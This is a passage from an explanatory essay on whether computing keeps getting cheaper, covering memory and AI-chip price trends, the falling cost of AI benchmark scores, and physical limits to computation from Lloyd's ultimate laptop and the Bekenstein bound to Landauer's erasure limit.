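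A stack of 16 dies uses as much silicon as 16 separate dies, so stacking saves space and shortens connections but does not lower the cost per bit. Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks and denser dies are harder to make. The price of DDR4, an ordinary kind of DRAM, fell to 54 percent of its 2022 level by 2025, a rate that halves the price every 3.4 years. All memory prices rose sharply in 2026 when demand exceeded expectations, but Ma and Patterson expect both long-term trends to continue.

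Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, has done better, and its capacity still doubles every three years. The evidence on hard disks is less clear, because the 2014 survey came too soon after the floods in Thailand to show whether prices would return to their old trend.

### Koomey's law

Koomey and colleagues found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016), by Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger in Electronic Design, reports that efficiency at full load rose more than ten-billionfold between the mid-1940s and 2000. Growth then slowed, largely because engineers had relied on lowering voltages to save energy, and this became harder. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016) puts the new doubling time at 2.6 years. Figures of 2.5 and 2.7 years elsewhere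 describe the same slowdown.

At the old rate, efficiency would have risen about 50,000-fold between 2000 and 2025. At the new one, it rises less than 800-fold.

The single line that Koomey and colleagues fitted in 2011 doesn't show this slowdown. By the end of their data, the slowdown had lasted nine years and left the values a factor of about 4.5 below the earlier trend, but nine years at the end of a 63-year record have little effect on such a fit. The longer the record, the more certain the average rate looks, and the longer a change in the rate takes to show up in it.

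Supercomputers provide a newer and much larger sample. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the best energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. They used data on 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers (University of Granada, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*). At these rates, performance rose about 42-fold per decade and efficiency only about 21-fold, and the remaining factor of two came from using more electricity.

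Published figures differ on how fast the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also reports growth of 40 percent a year but converts it to a doubling time of 2.7 years, although that rate means doubling every 2.1 years. It also says that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies doubling every 2.5 years. None of these figures comes close to the old rate of Koomey's law.

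Efficiency in everyday use improved faster than efficiency at full load, because most computers are idle most of the time and engineers greatly reduced the power that an idle machine draws. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, used the chip maker AMD's plans to forecast that this gain would continue until 2020, while efficiency at full load kept doubling every 2.7 years. Once standby power is close to zero, further savings have to come from the energy a machine uses while it is working.

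### Price-performance and the older curves

Price-performance is the fairest measure for testing Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because it is the one he plotted. The curves fitted to older data differ widely in how much more computation they predict a dollar would buy in 2025 than in 2000.

| Curve | Predicted gain, 2000–2025 |
|---|---|
| Exponential that doubles every 18 months, roughly the average since 1945 | 100,000-fold |
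| Kurzweil's double exponential | 20 million-fold |
| Hyperbola fitted to an imaginary technology with one break in 1945 | about 10¹⁵-fold |

The hyperbola is only an example, and one with a later singularity would predict less.

According to Epoch AI's overview, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of simple cores and were originally made for drawing images. An earlier Epoch AI study found doubling times of 2.95 years for the best GPUs at each date and 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used. These doubling times are all longer than Nordhaus's 1.1 years for 1995 to 2006, so they show no acceleration.

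The newest series appears more favourable to acceleration. Epoch AI calculated the performance per real dollar of 24 kinds of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, weighted by spending. It rose 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. But it grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

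Three years with one major new chip generation are too few to establish a new trend, and the statistical range doesn't account for the possibility that this generation was unusually good. A longer comparison removes most of the apparent speed-up. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, gives about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 did in early 2023. The A100 dates from 2020, so this is a doubling about every two and a half years, the same as the longer trend.

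The average also depends on who sells the chips. Google's TPU v6e performs about two and a half times as many operations per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. But Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have the TPU made, while the prices it uses for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's margin. If buyers moved to chips of their own design, price-performance would jump without any advance in technology.

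In late 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴ if the $1,000 is in dollars of 2000. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10¹⁶, about 150 times the inflation-adjusted figure. It passes that figure around 2018, so his forecast was about seven years too early. That isn't bad for a forecast made in 2001, but the error matters for his theory, because he predicted that the doubling time would fall below one year and it didn't.

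The same figure fits steady growth better. It is about 130,000 times the 2.5 billion calculations per second that Kurzweil's curve gives for 2000, which is very close to what doubling every 18 months would produce. This is why charts that extend his record from ordinary processors through GPUs to AI chips look so straight.

But the calculation favours 2025 hardware. It compares the price of a complete computer in 2000 with the 2025 price of an accelerator card, which needs a server to run. It also treats an 8-bit multiplication on a chip built only for that purpose as equal to a calculation on a general-purpose machine. That may be reasonable for training neural networks, but a payroll program or a web browser gains very little from such a chip. Computing as a whole has kept to its post-war rate only if buyers want the kind of computation that has become cheap.

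Peak arithmetic speed can overstate progress even for AI. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold. A chip that produces text one piece at a time often has to wait for data, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Designers have begun to address this problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures reflect a large increase in the number of chips as well as improvements in the chips themselves.

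### Which gains can engineers repeat?

Comparing the two Nvidia chips also helps separate the sources of progress. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of a P100 when each operation is weighted by its number of bits, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as four 4-bit operations. Counting all operations equally would raise the gain to about 800-fold, or nearly ten doublings.

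| Source of the gain, 2016–2025 | Approximate factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 5 | 2.4 |
| More silicon per chip | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Specialised circuits and faster clocks | 15 | 3.9 |
| Numbers with 4 bits instead of 16 | 4 | 2.0 |

The split is rough because these sources overlap. For instance, a circuit that multiplies short numbers needs fewer transistors, so some of the gain in the third row belongs in the fourth. Still, smaller transistors account for only about a quarter of the doublings. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, holds precision constant at 16 bits and also treats special number formats and tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers) as additional improvements.

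Lower precision is the clearest example of a one-time gain. AI developers went from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and each halving roughly doubled the speed. Only two more halvings would bring 4-bit numbers down to a single bit, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains were gone by 2025.

The gains from specialisation also run out, though less predictably. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy and area on fetching instructions and moving data. A circuit that only multiplies matrices avoids most of this overhead, but that saving can be made only once. Designers could build specialised circuits for other tasks, or for a new kind of AI that needed different arithmetic, but this would not make matrix multiplication any faster.

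Manufacturers can keep adding silicon to make larger chips, but each addition costs money and uses power, so performance rises much faster than price-performance. The two dies in a GB300 are each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is why Nvidia joined two together. A package could hold more dies, but it would cost more.

Stacking can also continue for some time, but each doubling of density takes more layers than the last. Starting from a single layer, the first doubling takes one more layer, the next takes two, then four, then eight. Stacks are also harder to cool because they have less surface per unit of volume than the same dies laid side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest putting processors and memory in one stack and running the processors slowly enough to keep them cool, which works for generating text because memory, rather than processor speed,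 is the bottleneck.

Transistor density is the only source of growth in the table that has kept doubling for sixty years, and it now doubles at little more than half its former rate. If the other gains stopped and each transistor did the same work as before, price-performance would grow only as fast as transistors per dollar, which doubled about every seven years between the P100 and the GB300. Prices could fall faster if Nvidia's margin shrank, but that gain would also happen only once.

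### The price of a given AI score

One recent series has a far shorter doubling time than any of these. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test, has fallen 13-fold a year, halving about every three months. It halves six times as often as the price of computation.

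*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter since 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021. The estimate uses the lowest price of reaching each score at each date on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The rate ranges from 7-fold a year on some games to 19-fold on some mathematics. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

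The hyperbola fitted to the imaginary technology predicts a doubling time of about three months by 2025, almost exactly what Roodman and Bye found. The match is an accident because the two numbers measure different things, so it is not a reason to add their series to the end of the historical record as evidence of superexponential growth.

The price of reaching a score has three parts:

price of a score = operations needed × hardware cost per operation × markup

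A series on hardware price-performance follows only the middle term. In the benchmark series all three terms can change, and the first has changed greatly because better algorithms let a model reach the same score with fewer operations on the same chip. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. This cuts the computation per piece of text 18-fold.

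Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling AI prices. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, somewhat more slowly than Roodman and Bye's figure. To isolate technical progress, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the markup on these low. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed about 3-fold a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the hardware part of their calculation as about 1.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. So even research that finds AI prices falling this fast uses an ordinary trend for hardware.

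With these two rates, joining the series produces a false acceleration. If hardware had improved 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold a year throughout the past fifty years, a chart of hardware price-performance up to 2021, continued with benchmark prices after that, would show the doubling time dropping from 2.6 years to six months, even though neither hardware nor algorithms had sped up. Gray's yearly doubling after 1985, which combined hardware with software, has the same defect on a smaller scale.

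The older record could in principle be corrected by adding algorithms, but no single correction would suit all tasks. Zhang cites a study by Sherry and Thompson, who found that nearly half of the algorithms they examined had not improved, while 14 percent had improved faster than Moore's law. A corrected history of sorting would therefore differ greatly from one of image recognition. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves software out. It also holds precision at 32 bits and excludes electricity and cooling costs, which makes the series narrow but consistent.

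Prices are also hard to interpret because the markup varies. AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, and one reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering the companies' losses. Some costs have also moved from running models to training them. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for longer than usual, or on the answers of a larger one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computation in training. The price of an answer then falls partly because the developer has spent more on training.

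Even by itself, the benchmark series doesn't show accelerating growth at a fixed level of ability. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The average stays high partly because models keep reaching new scores, whose prices fall steeply at first. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, because these models are larger and reason more before answering.

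The benchmark series is still the better guide to what AI can do for a dollar, and its decline is very steep. But it is little help in predicting how soon hardware will reach a physical limit. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations makes an answer cheaper without making transistors smaller or reducing the energy that each operation uses.

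## How fast and how densely can matter compute?

Nobody knows what technology will replace today's chips, but physics sets some limits that apply to every technology. A machine computes by changing between distinguishable physical states. Its energy determines how quickly it can change state, and the number of distinguishable states determines how much information it can store. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), used these principles to calculate that an "ultimate laptop", with one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

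The figure is correct as a calculation, but it assumes that the whole kilogram turns into energy. If the matter stays in the form of atoms, the limit is nearer 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Squeezing the laptop into a black hole would not add any operations.

### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

A quantum state is generally a combination of components that each have a definite energy. Each component cycles at a rate that increases with its energy, so the components gradually drift out of step. If they come to cancel exactly, the system has reached a state perfectly distinguishable from the one it started in.

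Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved how soon this can happen. Let pₙ be the weight of the component with energy Eₙ, counted from the lowest energy the system can have. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = sum over all n of pₙ × e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

The proof uses an inequality that holds for every x from zero upward:

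cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Setting x = Eₙt/ħ, multiplying by pₙ and adding up all the components gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

where E is the average energy, and Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, which leaves

t ≥ πħ/(2E)

A system with energy E can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

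A state that combines two energy levels equally, one at zero and one at 2E, reaches this limit exactly, but it only flips back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a system running through a long sequence of different states can take only half as many steps in the same time. Lloyd uses the higher figure, since flipping a bit takes only two states. An older limit depends on the spread of the energies instead of their average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) combined the two limits in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* and proved that a system can reach the combined limit only if the spread equals the average.

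*Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) finds that superconducting quantum computers already work close to the limit for the tiny amount of energy in their gates. Ordinary chips are far from it. According to Reilly and Lloyd's *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), a transistor in a 5-nanometre process uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. The theorem would let that much energy flip a bit in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, but a processor's clock cycle is about 60 million times as long.

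### One kilogram in one litre

A kilogram of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². Multiplying this energy by 6 × 10³³ operations per second per joule gives Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Parallel design cannot raise this total. Dividing the energy among a million gates makes each one a million times slower, so together they do exactly as much as one gate with all the energy. The division only affects which problems suit the machine. Many slow gates are good for work that splits into independent parts, and a few fast ones are better when each step needs the result of the last.

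The limit on memory comes from thermodynamics. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, and its entropy is S = k ln W, so the number of bits is S/(k ln 2). The memory is therefore largest when the entropy is as high as the energy and volume permit. Lloyd estimated this maximum by treating the litre as a box of pure radiation. The energy of such a box is

E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³)

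With an energy E of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre, the temperature T is 590 million kelvins. The entropy of the radiation is 4E/(3T), or 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which is equivalent to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

This is only an estimate, because an exact answer would require a complete theory of elementary particles. But even if there were 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle as the estimate assumes, the memory would be only ten times larger.

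Each bit in the ultimate laptop could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light needs a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop's one-litre volume, so a bit would flip almost ten billion times before a signal from one side reached the other. The laptop would therefore have to be extremely parallel.

### What the higher figure demands

A litre of radiation at 590 million kelvins is almost forty times as hot as the centre of the Sun and has over a thousand times the pressure. *Black Hole Computers*, a Scientific American article by Lloyd and the physicist Jack Ng, points out that converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy releases as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb. Anyone using the radiation as a computer would have to contain the explosion and control every particle in it.

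It is also unclear how to convert the matter into radiation. Protons and neutrons don't turn into radiation in any process physicists have observed, because the total number of such particles, minus their antiparticles, stays the same. Lloyd sets this rule aside, arguing that black holes would break it when they form and evaporate.

To correct errors, a computer must erase the faulty bits, which releases heat. The hot surface of the one-litre laptop could radiate away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so at most about one operation in ten billion could go wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through the machine, slightly more than the total output of the Sun. The laptop would use the energy equivalent of its own mass about every fifth of a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that it would need to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

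His estimate for ordinary matter avoids the explosion. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and each could in principle store one bit, as individual nuclei and atoms already do in some quantum computers. The electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times each second, or 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, flipping a bit at that rate takes 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of a chemical bond. Gates that used much more energy would tend to break the bonds holding the computer together.

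Chips are still very far from this limit. Katz and Kotler (2026), in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, give the example of a graphics chip that performs 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a volume of 744 cubic millimetres. That much silicon weighs about 1.7 grams, so a kilogram of such chips would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The atomic limit is 5 × 10²¹ times higher. (The real gap is somewhat smaller, because each arithmetic operation consists of many flips of single bits.)

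The atomic computer would also have serious problems. Reading out 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take more than 3,000 years. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, erasing the errors at room temperature would release about three gigawatts of heat from a single kilogram, which is the output of several large power stations.

The ultimate laptop is about 50 billion times faster than the atomic computer, though both fill a litre. The whole advantage comes from releasing the energy in the matter. So computers could not gain another ten or eleven powers of ten beyond the atomic limit through miniaturization alone; they would need a new way to control energy.

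### Ways round the speed limit

Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reports that Levitin called the limit "an absolute law of nature" that no choice of hardware or algorithm could beat. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which limits how quickly a system can reach a perfectly distinguishable state. The theorem limits computing speed only if every logical operation requires such a change.

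Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a counterexample. His quantum computer contains a clock that tracks which step comes next, and the clock is in many positions at once. For a million-step calculation, its position is spread over about a million steps. Blank steps before and after the calculation ensure that none of the work has been done at the start and nearly all of it has been done by the end. Because the spread is so wide, the clock's state overlaps heavily with its recent states as it advances, and the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states while completing a million operations. For a given energy, the number of operations per second rises without limit as calculations get longer.

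This does not make unlimited speed possible. If the forces between the machine's parts have a fixed strength, the clock runs no faster and the machine just needs less energy. Nobody knows whether such a computer could withstand noise. Jordan also suggests recovering a speed limit by assuming a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed. An operation on two neighbouring bits then takes at least as long as light needs to travel between them.

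Jordan's objection is right about the theorem, but this alternative limit is close to Lloyd's. With 10²⁵ nuclei in a litre, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, which allows about 3 × 10⁴² operations per second, a few hundred times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. In the ultimate laptop, the bits are so close together that the same calculation gives about 9 × 10⁵⁰, less than twice his figure.

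Relativity can shorten a person's wait for a calculation, but it doesn't make the computer do more operations per second of its own time. In the twin paradox, a traveller who accelerates ages less than a twin who doesn't, so someone could leave a computer running, go on a fast journey and come back to a finished calculation. By the formula in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026), a person who accelerated at one g for 20 years could give a computer that coasted to the same meeting point nearly 29,000 years to work.

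In some curved spacetimes, such as those of certain rotating, charged black holes, general relativity alone would give the computer infinite time. Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. For instance, acceleration makes empty space appear hot, so a traveller who can survive a temperature T gains at most a factor of e^(πkTt/ħ) during a journey that takes time t by the traveller's own clock. At room temperature, the exponent grows by about 10¹⁴ each second, so the limit rules out an infinite gain but allows almost any finite one.

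### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size. If a sphere of radius R encloses a system with total energy E, including the energy of its mass, then

number of bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times the memory of the ultimate laptop, so thermodynamics sets a far stricter limit at that size.

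Bekenstein derived the bound from a thought experiment with black holes. If a system with too much entropy for its size and energy fell into a black hole, the total entropy of the universe would go down. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes it as a conjecture and explains why it is hard to state precisely. For example, the energy of a box of radiation should include the energy of its walls, but without walls it isn't clear where the system ends.

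A more exact version of the bound measures both entropy and energy relative to empty space. *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008) proves this version, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that it relies only on quantum mechanics and special relativity. The bound therefore doesn't depend on an unknown theory of quantum gravity, even though black holes inspired it.

It is still not entirely clear what the Bekenstein bound limits. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) tested it on a communication channel and found that ordinary bits and quantum bits obey it, so it appears to hold for a computer's ordinary memory. A weaker kind of quantum information, which they call zero-bits, can exceed the bound unless restrictions apply to both the sender and the receiver.

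### Compression to a black hole

The Bekenstein bound is proportional to the radius R, so shrinking a computer without changing its energy lowers the maximum amount of memory it can have. The computer can shrink until it becomes a black hole, which reaches the bound exactly. A one-kilogram computer becomes a black hole at a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than the radius of a proton.

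The energy is the same as before, so the hole can still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. But its memory is only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes, which would fit on a couple of hundred large hard disks. A black hole's memory is proportional to its surface area, and this hole's surface is extremely small.

Compression does speed up communication. Each bit flips about every 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds, and light needs less than a quarter of that time to travel halfway round the hole, so every bit can influence every other between one operation and the next. The black hole could therefore carry out one long chain of dependent steps at full speed. In the laptop, each bit flips ten billion times while light crosses the machine, which makes it good only at parallel work.

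Black holes lose energy through the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last only about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, enough for at most 10³² operations. The atomic computer would do that many in ten nanoseconds and then keep running. Scientific American puts the hole's lifetime at 10⁻²¹ seconds, while the formula in Reilly and Lloyd gives almost 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the hole can emit, which physicists don't know for such high temperatures.

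Even this black hole has a radius of about 90 million Planck lengths. A black hole with a radius of two Planck lengths would weigh 22 micrograms, and the same formula gives it a memory of 18 bits, although the formula is probably unreliable at that size.

The table compares how much computing these computers do in total and per unit of volume. For the black hole, the volume is that of an ordinary sphere with the same radius.

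| Computer | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per second per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chip | 3 × 10¹⁵ | – | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter in a litre | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10⁴³ |
| 1 kg of radiation in a litre | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵³ |
| 1 kg black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹³⁰ |
| One operation per Planck volume per Planck time | – | – | 4 × 10¹⁴⁷ |

Compressing the litre of radiation into a black hole increases the density of computation by a factor of 10^77 but does not increase the number of operations per second. An extrapolation of density towards the Planck scale could therefore show enormous progress even if a kilogram of computer performed no more operations per second than before.

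Quantum computers complicate the last row. Katz and Kotler estimate that a classical machine would need at least 2ⁿ ordinary operations to imitate a quantum computer with n error-corrected quantum bits. By that count, a computer with 525 such bits, running for a year in a large laboratory, would exceed one operation per Planck volume per Planck time. But the quantum computer itself would perform far fewer operations, and its parts would be of ordinary size. A successful run would be evidence against theories in which nature works like a classical computer with Planck-sized parts.

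### What depends on quantum gravity

The black hole's computing speed follows from its energy, and its memory follows from a formula for black hole entropy that most physicists accept but nobody has tested experimentally. To get useful work from the hole, somebody would have to program it and read the answer from its radiation. Both depend on what happens to matter that falls in.

Hawking originally calculated that the radiation was random, which would mean it could contain no answer. Most physicists now think the information comes out scrambled. *Black Holes are about Quantum Information* (2026) describes influential work by Patrick Hayden and John Preskill that treats a black hole as processing information without destroying it. Fully explaining how the information gets out will probably require a theory of quantum gravity.

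In 2000, Lloyd left open whether such a computer was possible even in principle. Reilly and Lloyd are more doubtful, calling error correction apparently intractable even for very small black holes. A black hole performs some 10³² operations but can hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, so a record of its errors would fill the memory unless fewer than about one operation in 10¹⁵ went wrong.

Reading the answer may be even harder. Harlow and Hayden argue in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* (2013) that the time needed to decode the radiation grows exponentially with the black hole's entropy. Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) that a fast general method would let quantum computers solve a class of problems that most experts believe are too hard for them. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, which would evaporate in about 10⁶⁷ years, decoding might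 take 2 to the power of 10⁶⁷ years. This argument concerns black holes in general, so it doesn't rule out a program whose answer could be read, but nobody has suggested one.

The closest existing thing to such a computer is a particle collision. Lloyd estimates that when two heavy nuclei collide at nearly the speed of light, they have time for about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. Physicists can choose the input by preparing the nuclei, but the collision computes only its own outcome.

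### The cosmic bound

These limits apply to a fixed amount of matter, but a civilization could collect more. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much it could ever collect and process.

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. If the cause is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, the expansion rate H will settle at a constant value. Anything farther away than c/H, about 14 billion light years, will then recede faster than light and be permanently out of reach.

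Suppose a civilization sends out self-copying machines at almost the speed of light, and these convert any matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines need time to get there and the radiation needs time to return, so the civilization can use only matter within half the horizon distance, which is an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe also stretches the radiation on its way back, leaving an eighth of its energy on average. The civilization therefore receives at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

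The expansion also determines how far this energy goes. The horizon gives off faint radiation with a temperature of

T = ħH/(2πk)

which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A computer can't stay colder than its surroundings without spending energy on cooling, and at this temperature each bit costs at least kT ln 2, about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the energy by the cost per bit gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. This is a total for the entire future, not a rate per second.

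Machines could process matter where they find it, which would avoid the loss in transit to the centre, but distant computers would soon lose contact with the centre. Krauss and Starkman found that this method yields only about a sixth as much. If the acceleration of the universe's expansion increases with time, the bound is much lower.

The weakest point is the energy required per bit, which applies to erasing information or sending it through a noisy channel. In principle, a computer can perform many operations without erasing anything, so the bound is safer as a limit on the information a civilization can store or discard than on the number of operations it can perform. Correcting errors would still use up energy, so the number of operations would probably be finite too.

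### Limits that engineers meet first

These figures are little help in predicting the next few decades of chips. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, distinguishes limits that follow from basic physics from limits in materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. He considers the limits of Lloyd and of Krauss and Starkman "too loose to obstruct" practical computers, which reach the other kinds of limits much sooner.

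Some of the tighter limits come from the size of atoms. By 2014, the insulating layer between a transistor's gate and the silicon was only several atoms thick, so current leaked through it and a few missing atoms could change how the transistor behaved.

Wires are often a bigger obstacle than transistors. Thinner wires have more resistance, and wires that lie closer together slow each other's signals, so making a chip's wiring denser also makes it slower. Markov reports that signals could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle, and that 50 to 80 percent of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals along the wires.

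If the transistors in the graphics chip described by Katz and Kotler worked as fast as the speed of light permits, they could be half a millimetre apart and still deliver the chip's performance. They are actually about 50 nanometres apart, or 10,000 times closer. Packing them more tightly would do little good if heat and wiring keep them as slow as they are now.

Markov found one reasonably tight limit from basic physics on how much parallel processors can speed up a calculation. In t steps, signals can reach a number of processors proportional to t² on a flat chip or t³ in a solid block. Each processor performs at most t steps in that time, so the total work contributing to the answer is at most proportional to t³ or t⁴. Leaving out constant factors, a calculation that takes a single processor 10¹² steps therefore needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block, however many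 processors there are. Building upwards helps, but much less than you would expect from the number of processors added.

Engineers can get around some limits, as they did with the 100-nanometre barrier for transistors. Chip makers print circuits with light, and the standard formula for image sharpness put the smallest features that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could print at about 69 nanometres. The formula still held, but engineers got around it by distorting the stencils so that the blurred image came out right, and they used the same light to make chips of the 22-nanometre generation and later ones.

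Other limits hold, like the one on clock speed that the industry didn't foresee in its roadmaps. In Markov's view, little room is left for making parts smaller, but matter still contains plenty of energy that computers don't use. Any machine that used it would have to get rid of the heat.

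## Does making parts smaller keep making computing cheaper?

Extrapolating to the Planck scale assumes that smaller parts will keep using less energy per operation, as transistors have since the first chips. Vidal gives low energy use as one reason to expect miniaturization to continue. But energy use has a minimum that doesn't depend on size, and below about a nanometre, a switch that dissipates its energy after every operation uses more energy as it shrinks.

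The energy that chips use produces heat, and it also limits how cheap computing can get. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the example of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that sold for $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If such chips became free, the electricity would still have to be paid for, so computing would get only 11 times cheaper. Any further fall in price would have to come from cheaper electricity or less energy per operation.

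### Why erasing a bit costs energy

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit arises because erasing a bit must release heat. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference must survive elsewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby atoms. This doubles the number of possible states of the surroundings, which raises their entropy by k ln 2 and, at temperature T, requires kT ln 2 of heat. Michael Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing* describes information as entropy that somebody knows, which becomes ordinary entropy again when it is forgotten.

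So the heat comes from losing the old value, not from changing it. If a cell is known to hold 1, flipping it to 0 need not release any heat, because one known state becomes another. A device could measure an unknown cell first and flip it only if necessary, but it would later have to erase its record of the measurement, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

IEEE's *Reversible Computing* explains that ordinary logic gates such as AND and OR erase information because different inputs can give the same output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, two bits of information go in and 0.8 bits come out. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it.

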